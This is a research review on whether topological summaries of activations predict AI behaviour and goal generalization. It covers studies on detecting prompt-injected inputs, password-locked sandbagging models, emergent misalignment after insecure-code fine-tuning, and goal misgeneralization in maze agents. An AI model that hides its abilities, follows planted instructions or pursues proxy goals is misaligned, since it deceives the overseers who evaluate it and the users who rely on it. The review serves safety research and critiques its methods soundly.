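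For language models in ordinary use, at least one careful comparison found that reading a model's activations has not yet improved forecasts of its behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to see what changed them. AI agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the results no better than agents that read only the transcript. The tools were not topological, and editing a prompt is not the same as shifting away from the training data. But the comparison includes a baseline of forecasts made from transcripts alone. The bracket experiments could not provide a similar baseline, because their models gave almost identical answers on familiar strings, which left an outside observer no basis for a forecast. A real model's transcripts contain many clues, so a topological summary would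 have to improve on forecasts made from those clues.

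## What has topology shown about language models and alignment training?

Alignment training is further training meant to make a language model behave as people want, such as by answering helpfully and refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have used persistent homology to track this training, to detect manipulated inputs, and as part of the training itself. Their studies measured the shape of activations, how often models refused, whether answers were correct, or how highly other models rated the answers. None tested which goal a model would pursue in a new kind of situation.

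### Following four models through fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. TinyLlama, Gemma-3 and Mistral were base models, trained only to predict text, while Phi-3-mini had already learned to follow instructions. The team fine-tuned each model separately on helpful answers, harmless answers and a mixture of the two, all taken from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. They kept the training settings and random seed the same, so only the data differed.

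At regular checkpoints, the team ran each model on the same 750 prompts: 250 requests for help, 250 harmful requests and 250 benign prompts. They recorded the activations at each prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word) in five layers, so each group of prompts gave a cloud of 250 points per layer. They computed persistence diagrams for clusters and loops on random subsamples of each cloud, then reduced the diagrams to 41 summaries, such as the number of bars, the average birth and death, and persistent entropy. Most of the results below concern the harmful prompts and the fourth of the five layers.

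### An early burst of change

Malhotra and colleagues measured how fast the topology changed by calculating the Wasserstein distance between the loop diagrams of consecutive checkpoints. The distance rose and fell within the first 50 training steps, peaking at about step 20 in Gemma and between steps 5 and 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the share of all change that occurred in the first third of training was significantly larger than if the checkpoints had been in random order. Repeating the early steps with new seeds gave nearly the same curves.

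This burst also appeared in non-topological measurements. The distance each cloud's centre moved, its total variance and the average distance between its points all changed sharply at the same time. In Gemma, the centre and variance had almost stopped changing by about step 35, but the loops kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology captures a continuing reorganization that can't be seen from a cloud's position and spread.

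That may be true, but these controls are weak because they average over the whole cloud. If one point moves left and another moves right by the same distance, the centre stays where it was, but any loop through those points may change. A better control would be the average distance each prompt's activations moved between checkpoints. If that also stayed high after step 35, the loops would show only that individual points were still moving.

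Persistent entropy has a different problem. In the fine-tuned models, cluster entropy was close to its maximum, which depends only on the number of points. A subsample of 160 points has 159 finite cluster lifetimes, so its cluster entropy can be at most the natural logarithm of 159, or about 5.07. A random Gaussian cloud of matching size and dimension also had a cluster entropy of about 5.07. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that single summaries like this one are uninformative, and rely on how all 41 summaries change together.

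### Do helpful and harmless training leave different traces?

By the end of training, the three versions of each model had somewhat different summaries. In Gemma, a few loop features differed by one to two standard deviations between the two most different versions. With 41 features and three pairs of versions to choose from, some large differences could arise by chance.

The final differences also come from a single run per objective. The team tests significance by shuffling the labels "helpful", "harmless" and "mixed" among the runs and checking whether the true labels separate the runs more than shuffled ones. With only three runs, shuffling renames the runs and leaves the total separation unchanged, so the test can't produce a p-value. The team therefore trained three of the models with three seeds per objective, but analysed only the first 50 steps of those runs.

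| Model | Starting point | Runs with a significant early burst | p-value for separation of objectives, first 50 steps | Refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | Base | 3 of 3 | 0.998 | About 2–3% |
| Gemma-3, 1B | Base | 2 of 3 | 0.92 | About 2–3% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | Instruction-tuned | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 8–40% |
| Mistral, 7B | Base | 3 of 3 | 0.93 | About 2–3% |

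The objectives did not separate in these early steps. P-values this close to 1 mean that most random groupings separated the runs more than grouping them by objective did. One possible reason is that the seed affected the topology more than the objective did. Each objective used the same three seeds, so grouping by objective balances out differences between seeds, while a random grouping usually doesn't. The late separation may still be real, but showing that would require full-length runs with several seeds.

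The objectives also changed the topology in similar ways. If we treat the 41 summaries as coordinates, training moves each model from one point to another, and the cosine of the angle between two movements measures how similar their directions are. The median cosine was between 0.79 and 0.94, depending on the model (angles of about 38 to 20 degrees). Harmless training generally moved a model farthest. A model trained for longer on helpful answers might therefore look like one trained on harmless answers, which makes it harder to identify the objective from the change in topology.

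The choice of starting model mattered more. Fine-tuning lowered the entropy of the cluster lifetimes in all three base models but raised it in Phi-3. Malhotra and colleagues attribute this to Phi-3's earlier instruction training. However, Phi-3 was the only such model in the study, so its architecture or original training data could be responsible instead.

### Changes in shape and changes in behaviour

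The refusal rate on harmful prompts is this study's closest measure of what a model is trying to do. In the base models, it stayed at 2–3% (one or two of 60 prompts) throughout, even after harmless training. In Phi-3, the rate reached 8–40%, depending on the objective.

Malhotra and colleagues argue that topology reveals changes in the base models that don't show up in refusals. These changes in activations could be an early sign of a later change in behaviour or could be irrelevant, and it was still unclear which when the runs ended. The models' next-token probabilities, a more sensitive measure of behaviour than refusals, did shift. This shift peaked one checkpoint after the topological peak in five of nine runs and at the same checkpoint in the other four. One checkpoint is five training steps, the smallest lead the experiment could detect.

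All the study's prompts came from HH-RLHF, the source of the training data, so it did not test whether any of the 41 summaries predicts a model's later behaviour on new kinds of prompts. A test would have to use summaries from familiar prompts to predict, for example, refusals in another language, across many runs with similar refusal rates on familiar prompts.

### A signature of manipulated inputs

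Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, used the same 41 summaries to compare clean inputs with inputs in which an attacker had planted an instruction. They studied six instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 70 billion weights, from the Phi-3, Mistral and LLaMA3 families. For each layer they examined, they drew 64 batches of 4,096 activations from each kind of input and computed the summaries for each batch. A simple classifier then used the summaries to distinguish clean batches from attacked ones with 100% accuracy in every model and layer.

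In batches of manipulated inputs, clusters merged at larger distances, and there were usually fewer loops, which lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression, although the activations become more spread out. However, the number of loops showed no consistent trend in the largest LLaMA3 model, and one part of the pattern reversed in the last layer of two other models.

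The most important feature in Mistral was the average distance at which clusters merge (their "death"). This is a spanning-tree length, so a measure of spread computed without homology might have done as well. The paper includes one such measure, the average angle between activations after subtracting a baseline. This angle was also typically larger for manipulated inputs in deeper layers, but it wasn't used to build a classifier for comparison.

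### Why batches make the task easier

Fay and colleagues compared their method with classifiers that use the activations directly. The best of these in Mistral, linear discriminant analysis, was 99.5% accurate in the first layer and 100% in the four later layers tested. The topological method could therefore be at most half a percentage point more accurate, and the linear method had a harder task, because it classified one input at a time while the topological method classified batches of 4,096.

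Averaging over a batch can make a tiny difference large enough to classify inputs almost perfectly. Suppose some quantity is on average 0.1 standard deviations higher for manipulated inputs. It would classify single inputs with only about 52% accuracy. The average over 4,096 inputs has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so it would classify batches with more than 99.9% accuracy. A fair comparison would apply the linear methods to batches too.

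The batches used to test the classifier must also have shared many inputs with those used to fit it, because 64 batches of 4,096 require 262,144 activations and the whole dataset had only about 62,000 inputs. Malhotra and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, warn that treating overlapping subsamples as independent greatly exaggerates significance, and they avoid doing so in their main analysis.

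The dependence on batches also limits practical use. Batches of 100 were enough for perfect classification in Mistral's middle and last layers, but each batch had to be entirely clean or entirely manipulated. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026), in *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)*, object that such a method can't judge a single response. Their own method works on single responses, but its purpose is to identify which source document a response relied on. It removes one document at a time and measures how much the response's persistence diagram changes.

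In a further experiment, Fay and colleagues treated each unit as a point, with its activations in two neighbouring layers as coordinates. This gives one diagram per input, so no batches are needed. In Mistral, clean inputs had more total loop persistence in the early layers, and manipulated inputs had more from around layer 12. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pairing of units between the two layers, so it depended on how individual units behave across layers. However, they compared averages over 1,000 inputs of each kind and didn't report how well the method classifies a single input.

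A test on attacks designed to evade an earlier defence gave mixed results. Loops fell from 12 to 4 and formed at larger distances, as expected. But the attacked cloud also had fewer points, since it had 50 clusters to the clean cloud's 64 and each point starts as its own cluster, and fewer points can by themselves produce fewer loops. The average cluster death, the most important feature in the main experiment, fell from 55.4 to 51.7 when it should have risen. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few points that were very close together and note that the median did rise.

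### From manipulated inputs to hidden behaviour

Detecting a manipulated input doesn't reveal what the model will do with it. Fay and colleagues sorted manipulated inputs by whether the model followed the planted instruction, refused it or ignored it. They then compared the groups using the local dispersion ratio, a geometric measure of how evenly neighbouring activations spread across directions. In middle layers, the ratio was higher than for clean inputs when the model followed or ignored the instruction, and typically lower when it refused. The ratio therefore distinguished refusals from the other two outcomes, but it didn't distinguish following the instruction from ignoring it, which is the distinction that matters most for safety.

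They also trained two models to answer certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. Hiding an ability in this way is called sandbagging. It is closer to the worry about goals than a manipulated input is, because the model itself has two modes of behaviour. Topological summaries again separated the two modes perfectly in batches.

However, the direction of the difference wasn't consistent. In the last layer of Mistral, loops formed 14.7 units of distance later for manipulated inputs than for clean ones, but 14.6 units earlier when the model was hiding its ability than when it wasn't. In LLaMA3, they formed later in both cases. A developer who had learned from manipulated inputs to look for later loops would have misread Mistral when it was hiding its ability. The number of loops was more consistent and was lower in nearly every layer when either model was hiding its ability.

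The prompts in the two modes also differed, since only one set contained the password. Running both sets through an ordinary model would show how much of the difference comes from the extra text. The experiment triggered both modes before comparing them, so it didn't test whether a developer could discover the hidden mode without knowing the password, which an early warning would require.

### Topology as a training signal

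If the shape of activations affects how well good behaviour carries over to new prompts, changing the shape during training should help. Pan, Xu and Peng (2026), in *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried this by adding a term to the fine-tuning loss:

1. For each batch, represent every prompt and every correct answer as a point.
2. Build the minimum spanning tree of all these points, and keep only the edges that join a prompt to an answer. These are the "bridges".
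3. For each bridge, compare its direction with the direction in which the model's activations move from that prompt to its answer.
4. Add a penalty of one minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

A bridge may connect a prompt to another prompt's answer, because bridges are meant to capture how prompts in general relate to good answers. But the prompt points come from the model's last layer and the answer points from its input layer, so the two groups may lie far apart. If the gap between them is wider than the gaps within each group, the tree has only one bridge, and the penalty depends on a single prompt in the batch.

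Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations from the UltraChat dataset. They compared bridges with simpler choices of direction by scoring the answers with a separate model trained on human preferences.

| Direction rewarded in training | Preference score | Win rate against ordinary fine-tuning | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 64.2 | – | 0.45 |
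| Towards a random answer | 64.6 | 50.8% | 0.44 |
| Towards the prompt's own answer | 66.1 | 53.2% | 0.41 |
| Towards the nearest answer | 66.8 | 55.6% | 0.40 |
| Along spanning-tree bridges | 67.8 | 58.4% | 0.38 |

Pointing each prompt towards the nearest answer, which requires no homology, gave 2.6 of the 3.6 points gained. Only the remaining point could be due to the tree's global structure. Each result comes from a single training run, and the reported confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, so that one-point difference might disappear in a second run.

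Pan and colleagues tested whether the gain carries over to other data by giving the UltraChat models prompts from HH-RLHF without further training. The preference score rose from 62.1 to 65.4 and toxicity fell from 0.48 to 0.41, so most of the benefit carried over. But this test left out the nearest-answer method, so we don't know whether the topological part of the benefit carried over. The shift was also mild, because both datasets consist of English conversations with an assistant. In addition, the scores measure the average quality of the answers, not what goal the model had learned.

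The team also modified a later stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The standard version of their "Topological Preference Optimization" rewards movement in directions that represent better answers on each topic. Despite its name, it doesn't compute any homology. The harmlessness rate was 90.2% with ordinary training and 93.5% with this method. Adding persistent homology raised it to 94.1% and left the other scores almost unchanged, so most of the improvement came from the simpler method.

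*TopoTuner* (Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues, 2026) uses topology to make fine-tuning more efficient. It treats the rows of each weight matrix as points and measures how much the matrix's persistence diagram changes when a model learns one task. It then uses the resulting ranking to choose which matrices to leave unchanged when training on other tasks. The method beat LoRA, a popular way of training only small additions to the weights, in seven of nine comparisons of task performance. The paper describes the new tasks as out-of-domain, but the model still trains on each of them. The experiments therefore test whether the choice of matrices transfers between tasks, but not whether behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another.

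### An "alignment test" in a different sense

In *Persistent Convolution*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) propose a topological test of AI alignment that compares how a model arranges its inputs internally with how a person thinks the underlying concepts are related. This is an unusual sense of "alignment", which in AI safety means that a system pursues the goals people intend.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned an image model to recognize paintings by Turner, Serebriakova and Chagall. The human reference was a drawing of three separate clusters of points, one per artist. Stronger fine-tuning generally brought the cluster topology of the model's activations closer to the drawing's, while test accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%. The topological comparison therefore revealed differences between models with similar accuracy, much as loss barriers did for BERT.

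It didn't show that these differences matter for new inputs. A second experiment came close to testing this. Ashoff and Rodu trained five networks to classify shapes that gradually turn into one another, such as a triangle becoming a square. Some networks saw only clear examples, while others also saw ambiguous ones. The network with the narrowest training set arranged all the shapes in a smooth loop, and the one with the widest set formed tighter clusters. Ashoff and Rodu didn't check whether this structure predicts accuracy on the shapes left out of training, and they leave it to the developer to decide which structure is preferable.

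The test also doesn't measure which input each point represents. Ashoff and Rodu point out that swapping two points leaves the summaries unchanged. Three tidy clusters that each mixed paintings by all three artists could therefore match the drawing as well as three clusters that each contained one artist's paintings.

### Signals of unreliable answers

Other researchers use topology to detect when a language model's answer is wrong. Several methods build graphs from attention, with tokens as nodes and links between tokens that attend strongly to each other. *HalluZig* (2026) tracks how loops in these graphs appear and disappear from layer to layer. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) uses clusters to measure how strongly an answer is connected to its prompt. Its score can be interpreted geometrically as the total length of a minimum spanning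 forest.

*Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* (2026) reports that higher loop persistence was associated with correct answers on reasoning problems, with an AUC of 0.74 overall and between 0.70 and 0.78 on each of eight benchmarks. The consistency across arithmetic, symbolic and multi-step problems is encouraging. However, longer chains of reasoning may produce more loops, so comparing this result with length alone would help show what topology adds.

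These signals concern accuracy, and an accurate answer can still serve the wrong goal. A deceptive model may also represent the correct answer internally, so a method that detects confusion or guessing might miss a deliberate lie.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a language model misbehave in unrelated situations, is closer to a failure of goals. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes models that praise dictators and recommend crimes after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The code alone doesn't explain this, because presenting the same code as educational material largely prevents the broader misbehaviour (*TAME*, 2026).

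No published study appears to have measured the topology of these models, but simpler methods have had considerable success. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that was present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces misbehaviour to particular attention heads, and three of the five most important head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined.

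*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes closest to forecasting behaviour outside the fine-tuning data. It reports that a model's activations on test prompts before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards. This requires having the test prompts in advance. Any topological summary would need to improve on such predictions.

A topological summary might also miss the change altogether. If fine-tuning shifted every activation by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them and the persistence diagram would stay the same. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to be that uniform, so whether a summary would miss the change is an open question. A good test would be to compare a model trained on the insecure code alone with one trained on the same code presented in an educational setting. A summary that only reflected how much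 fine-tuning had changed a model might give similar values for both, even though only one misbehaves.

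## Can the goals of reinforcement learning agents be predicted, and has topology been tried on them?

In simple mazes, an agent's training history predicts its goal in unfamiliar conditions fairly well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes, then recorded which of two objects each agent went to in a maze containing both. This measures goals directly, but the predictions don't use topology or anything else inside the network. The few topological studies of agents so far have measured competence rather than goals.

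### Mazes with coloured shapes

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as an image and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal object earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns a reward of -0.1. The layout changes every episode, but the goal's colour and shape stay the same throughout a training stage of 3 million steps. There are 12 possible goal objects, which are black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring.

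Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, each on a different red or black goal, which produced 96 two-stage agents. They left out blue goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so blue would mostly have repeated the results for red. Further runs included a distractor, a second object that gave no reward, and brought the total to 298. All the agents had the same network design and learning settings.

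Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added the color green and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

Most of these choices have no right answer, because only 23 of the 276 pairs contain the object that an agent last learned to reach, and the reward did not define a correct choice for the others. The experiment therefore covers goal generalization broadly, not only goal misgeneralization.

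### Are the preferences consistent?

An agent might behave erratically when it faces two unfamiliar objects, and then it would make little sense to talk about its goal. To test this, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If one object leads another by 200 points, the agent should choose it 76% of the time. These scores can only describe consistent preferences. For example, if an agent favours crosses over rings and rings over diamonds, the scores imply that it favours crosses over diamonds even more strongly.

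They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. Nothing in the training required this consistency. The scores came from the same agent's choices in other unfamiliar mazes, so this is not yet a forecast of how a goal generalizes.

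### Salient features, early goals and order

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, which Brown and Young attribute to a known bias of convolutional networks towards shape. After training on a red cross, an agent strongly favoured crosses over red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond, however, strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

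That bias doesn't always decide the outcome. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went to the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not in shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result but found that changing only the random seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. It traces the behaviour to the colour channel that the agent happens to use to detect its goal.

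Early goals also persisted in Brown and Young's agents. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. Its second-stage mazes contained neither, so watching it there would not have revealed these preferences. Across all two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise similar agents that had never trained on them.

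When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature became stronger and the new feature was harder to learn. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the two goals shared no features.

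### Latent policy gradients, step by step

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small simulation of training, which they call latent policy gradients. Instead of a network with 4.8 million weights, it follows ten numbers:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise.
2. Give the simulated agent ten latent variables, w, which all start at the same value. The value of an object is v = φ·Sw, where S is a table called the saliency matrix. It sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of another.
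3. Turn values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in 100 steps, each in the direction that most increases p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the training goal and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is its entropy. The entropy term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect.
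5. Start the next stage from the final w of the previous one, and use the last w to predict the agent's choices.

The method has 57 adjustable numbers: 55 entries of S, the constant τ, and the starting value of w. Brown and Young fit them to the choices of many agents together, so every agent shares these numbers and only the training history differs.

Without a distractor, each step adds (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ to w. The factor 1 − τv shrinks as the goal's value v rises, and learning stops when v reaches 1/τ.

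Suppose S gives red and diamond a salience of 1 and cross a salience of 2, with no effects between features. Let w start at 0 and τ be 0.5, so learning stops at a value of 2. Before training on a red cross, v is 0 and p is 0.5. The first step is 1 × 0.25 × (1, 2), which adds 0.25 to the latent variable for red and 0.5 to the one for cross. Multiplying by salience gives red a value of 0.25 and cross a value of 1. The red cross now has a total value of 1.25, and the probability of reaching it rises from 50% to 78%.

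The next step is only about a quarter as large. When learning stops, red is worth 0.4 and cross 1.6. Cross is worth four times as much because its salience counts both in how fast its latent variable grows and in how that variable converts into value. If offered a blue cross and a red ring, this simulated agent would reach the cross first 67% of the time, the ring 20% of the time, and neither 13% of the time.

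The same arithmetic reproduces the effect of order. These are the values once each stage has run until learning stops.

| Simulated training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

If the red diamond comes first, red is already worth 1 when the second stage begins. The red cross then needs only one more point to reach 2, so the cross shape gains half as much value as it would have without the first stage. Persistence occurs because training on a red cross doesn't change the latent variables for blue and diamond in this example, so they keep their values. Brown and Young point out that a classic model of animal conditioning makes similar predictions, including that an already learned cue blocks learning about a new one.

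In the fitted model, the feature strengths (the diagonal entries of SSᵀ) are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 each for plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Diamond is weaker than blue and red, so "shape over colour" is only a tendency.

### Accuracy on unseen kinds of training

Brown and Young fitted the method to one kind of pipeline (a sequence of training stages) and tested it on another to see whether it could predict the effects of unfamiliar training. The table gives the average KL divergence between predicted and observed outcomes, which is 0 for perfect predictions.

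| Prediction method | Random held-out pipelines | Fitted to one-stage pipelines, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

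Although the method was developed without data from a second stage of training, its error on two-stage agents was half that of assigning equal probabilities. That baseline is easy to beat, but including the earlier stage also reduced the error by 30% compared with using the last stage alone. Accounting for the order of the stages helped much less, so order has a real effect but explains little of the overall variation.

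Brown and Young also report that the method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, compared with 77.28% when it used only the last stage. They fitted the method to these same agents and give no equivalent figure for unseen kinds of pipeline. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when they excluded episodes in which an agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest. Rescaling doesn't change which object the method favours, so the drop presumably comes from pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object. Such pairs count as near-ties before rescaling but not necessarily afterwards.

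Any method that gives each object a single score will leave some of the remaining error. Fitting separate scores directly to each agent's choices still leaves an error of 0.092, compared with 0.151 for latent policy gradients fitted to all the agents. A better such method for predicting these preferences, topological or not, could therefore reduce the error by at most 0.059.

### Predicting from history instead of internals

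Brown and Young compute the latent variables from the list of training goals, without using any agent's weights or activations. The method therefore makes the same prediction for any two agents with the same training history, even if they turn out differently.

How often that happens is unknown, because each of the 298 agents was trained with only one random seed. Brown and Young reply that having many related pipelines serves a similar purpose to repeating each one with different seeds. That is reasonable for estimating averages, such as the greater influence of crosses, but not for measuring how much two agents would differ if only their seeds were different. The switches from colour to shape under different seeds suggest that this difference can be large.

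The method also needs a list of the features that might matter, and other agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes to fit its 57 numbers. Brown and Young tested one network design and one learning algorithm. They also assume that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so goals that don't fit this assumption would need a different model.

Looking inside an agent could in principle avoid the first of these limits. It has worked when the policy is simple enough to read, but nobody can read the 4.8 million weights of a maze agent in this way. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a decision-tree policy, which is a set of if-then rules, in a grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. Reading the rules shows that they solve this particular layout but don't amount to seeking the goal. The paper then moves the goal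 and the lava to test for misgeneralization.

### A topological forecast of collisions

One study, *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Estimating Scenario Generalization in Crowd Motion Prediction* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2022), used a topological summary to predict how trained agents perform in new situations. The agents were simulated pedestrians, each following a learned policy to reach a destination without bumping into others. The predicted outcome was the average number of collisions when a policy trained on one group of scenarios was used in another. This measures competence, since every pedestrian is given its destination.

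They adapted the method that Corneanu and colleagues had designed for image classifiers. They trained a policy with reinforcement learning, computed the topological summary from 500 of its units at every training epoch, and fitted the regression to collisions in the training scenarios instead of to a gap in accuracy. To predict collisions in new scenarios, they ran the trained policy there, computed the summary again, and entered it into the regression. The method therefore needs data from the new scenarios and could not predict collisions before the policy is run in them.

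Their own measure, ISDQ, doesn't require a trained policy. It simulates each scenario 300 times with a simple rule-based model of walking, varying how strongly pedestrians avoid one another. It then calculates how much knowing the other pedestrians' paths reduces uncertainty about each pedestrian's path. Crowded bottlenecks score high and open spaces score low. A second term rewards varied training scenarios, but it doesn't affect comparisons between new scenarios for the same policy.

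The results below are for a policy trained on small random scenes.

| Test scenarios | Actual collisions | Topological prediction | ISDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes, as in training | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| University campus, filmed by drone | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1.36 |
| Evacuations, hallways and other standard tests | 3.39 | 0.49 | 3.66 |
| Busy train station | 15.34 | 0.47 | 6.16 |

The topological method predicted almost the same number of collisions for all four groups. It rated the train station as safe as the random scenes, although pedestrians there collided nearly 30 times as often. ISDQ ranked the four groups correctly, but its values are not collision counts, so only the ranking can be compared with the actual collisions.

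The topological method did somewhat better for a policy trained on the standard tests. It correctly ranked the train station as the worst, but it rated the random scenes no better than the standard tests, even though the random scenes had 0.81 collisions and the standard tests had 5.08.

This is weak evidence against topological summaries in general. Corneanu and colleagues designed their method for test data from the same source as the training data, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that assumption. Fitting the regression to the epochs of a single training run also gave it little information about the effect of changing the scenario. ISDQ's success is less impressive than it looks, since there were only four groups to rank. Qiao and colleagues treat the random scenes and the campus as tied, so a random ordering would have had a one in 12 chance of being correct.

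In this comparison, most of the variation in collisions came from how crowded the new scenarios were. ISDQ measures crowding directly, whereas a summary of a policy's activations can only reflect it indirectly. A predictor of performance may therefore succeed by measuring how difficult the new situation is, without revealing anything about the agent.

### Holes in the network of a learning agent

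Muller and colleagues (2024) studied how topology changes while agents learn and act. According to the survey by Ballester and colleagues, they built a graph from the network's response to each observation, measured connection strength as in Topological Uncertainty, and kept the connections above a threshold. They also joined two units in the same layer if some unit in the previous layer contributed almost equally to both.

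For each graph, they calculated Betti numbers, which count the holes of each dimension at that single threshold. In trained agents, the number of three-dimensional holes seemed to change when the agent switched actions, but results for lower dimensions were inconclusive. More complex environments seemed to produce more high-dimensional holes during training. Among networks of similar size, those with more holes near the end of training performed better. Units in later layers contributed most to the structure throughout training.

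These results concern behaviour and performance on the task the agents were learning. They don't include a test of generalization to changed conditions and don't show which goal an agent had learned. The networks were also small and fully connected, and Ballester and colleagues call for more experiments to validate the findings.

Another possible and simpler explanation is that weights or activations grow during training, so more connections exceed a fixed threshold, which by itself can change the number of holes. Comparing the Betti numbers with the number of connections would show whether the holes provide any additional information.

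Researchers have also used topology to improve learning rather than to predict its outcome. *TopoExplore* (2026), for example, uses homology to guide an agent's exploration.

### No direct test of topology on misgeneralizing agents

Five differently worded searches of the arXiv preprint server found no study that computes a topological summary on agents known to misgeneralize their goals. The searches did not cover the wider web or news, so they can't rule out such a study. The closest match, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), is about the geometry of regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) and cites earlier work on goal misgeneralization.

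Suitable agents already exist. The CoinRun agents are the best-known example, and the grid-world agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* include some that follow a proxy goal and others that are more robust. But these two grid-world groups also differ in training method, so a topological summary could separate them by detecting the method instead of the goal.

### What the maze agents would offer

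Brown and Young's agents have two advantages for such a test. Each agent's preference between two objects has been measured for 276 pairs, so a summary would have to predict a detailed ranking instead of a single yes or no. Brown and Young also released their code and data, so other researchers can reproduce the agents and record their activations.

The 96 two-stage agents without distractors also form eight groups of 12. The agents in each group finished training on the same goal but started from different ones. A researcher could run all 12 in the same familiar mazes, compute a topological summary of each agent's activations, and test whether it predicts which agents still favour blue objects or diamonds. Because the agents would all see the same images, the summary couldn't succeed just by reflecting what was in the maze.

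A topological summary could still succeed by detecting the first training goal, which the developer already knows. Latent policy gradients use that information to predict the agent's preferences without examining the network's internals, so they are the baseline to beat. A more demanding test would be to train many agents on the same pipeline with different seeds. Latent policy gradients would make the same prediction for all of them, so any success in predicting their different preferences would have to come from information inside the networks.

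## Could a topological summary tell one goal from another in principle?

Nobody seems to have tested topological summaries on misgeneralizing agents, but a toy example shows when such a test could succeed and when it would have to fail. The example reduces each CoinRun level to the position of the coin and the position of the level's end.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A coin and an exit are each at the left or right end, and reaching the exit ends the level. With 0 for left and 1 for right, the four possible levels are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Training uses only 00 and 11, where the coin and the exit are on the same side.

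| Level | Coin | Exit | In training? | Coin model's activation | Exit model's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Each model has one internal unit and walks to the side that the unit indicates. The coin model's unit tracks the coin, and the exit model's unit tracks the exit. On levels A and D the two units have identical activations, so no summary of those activations, topological or not, can distinguish the models.

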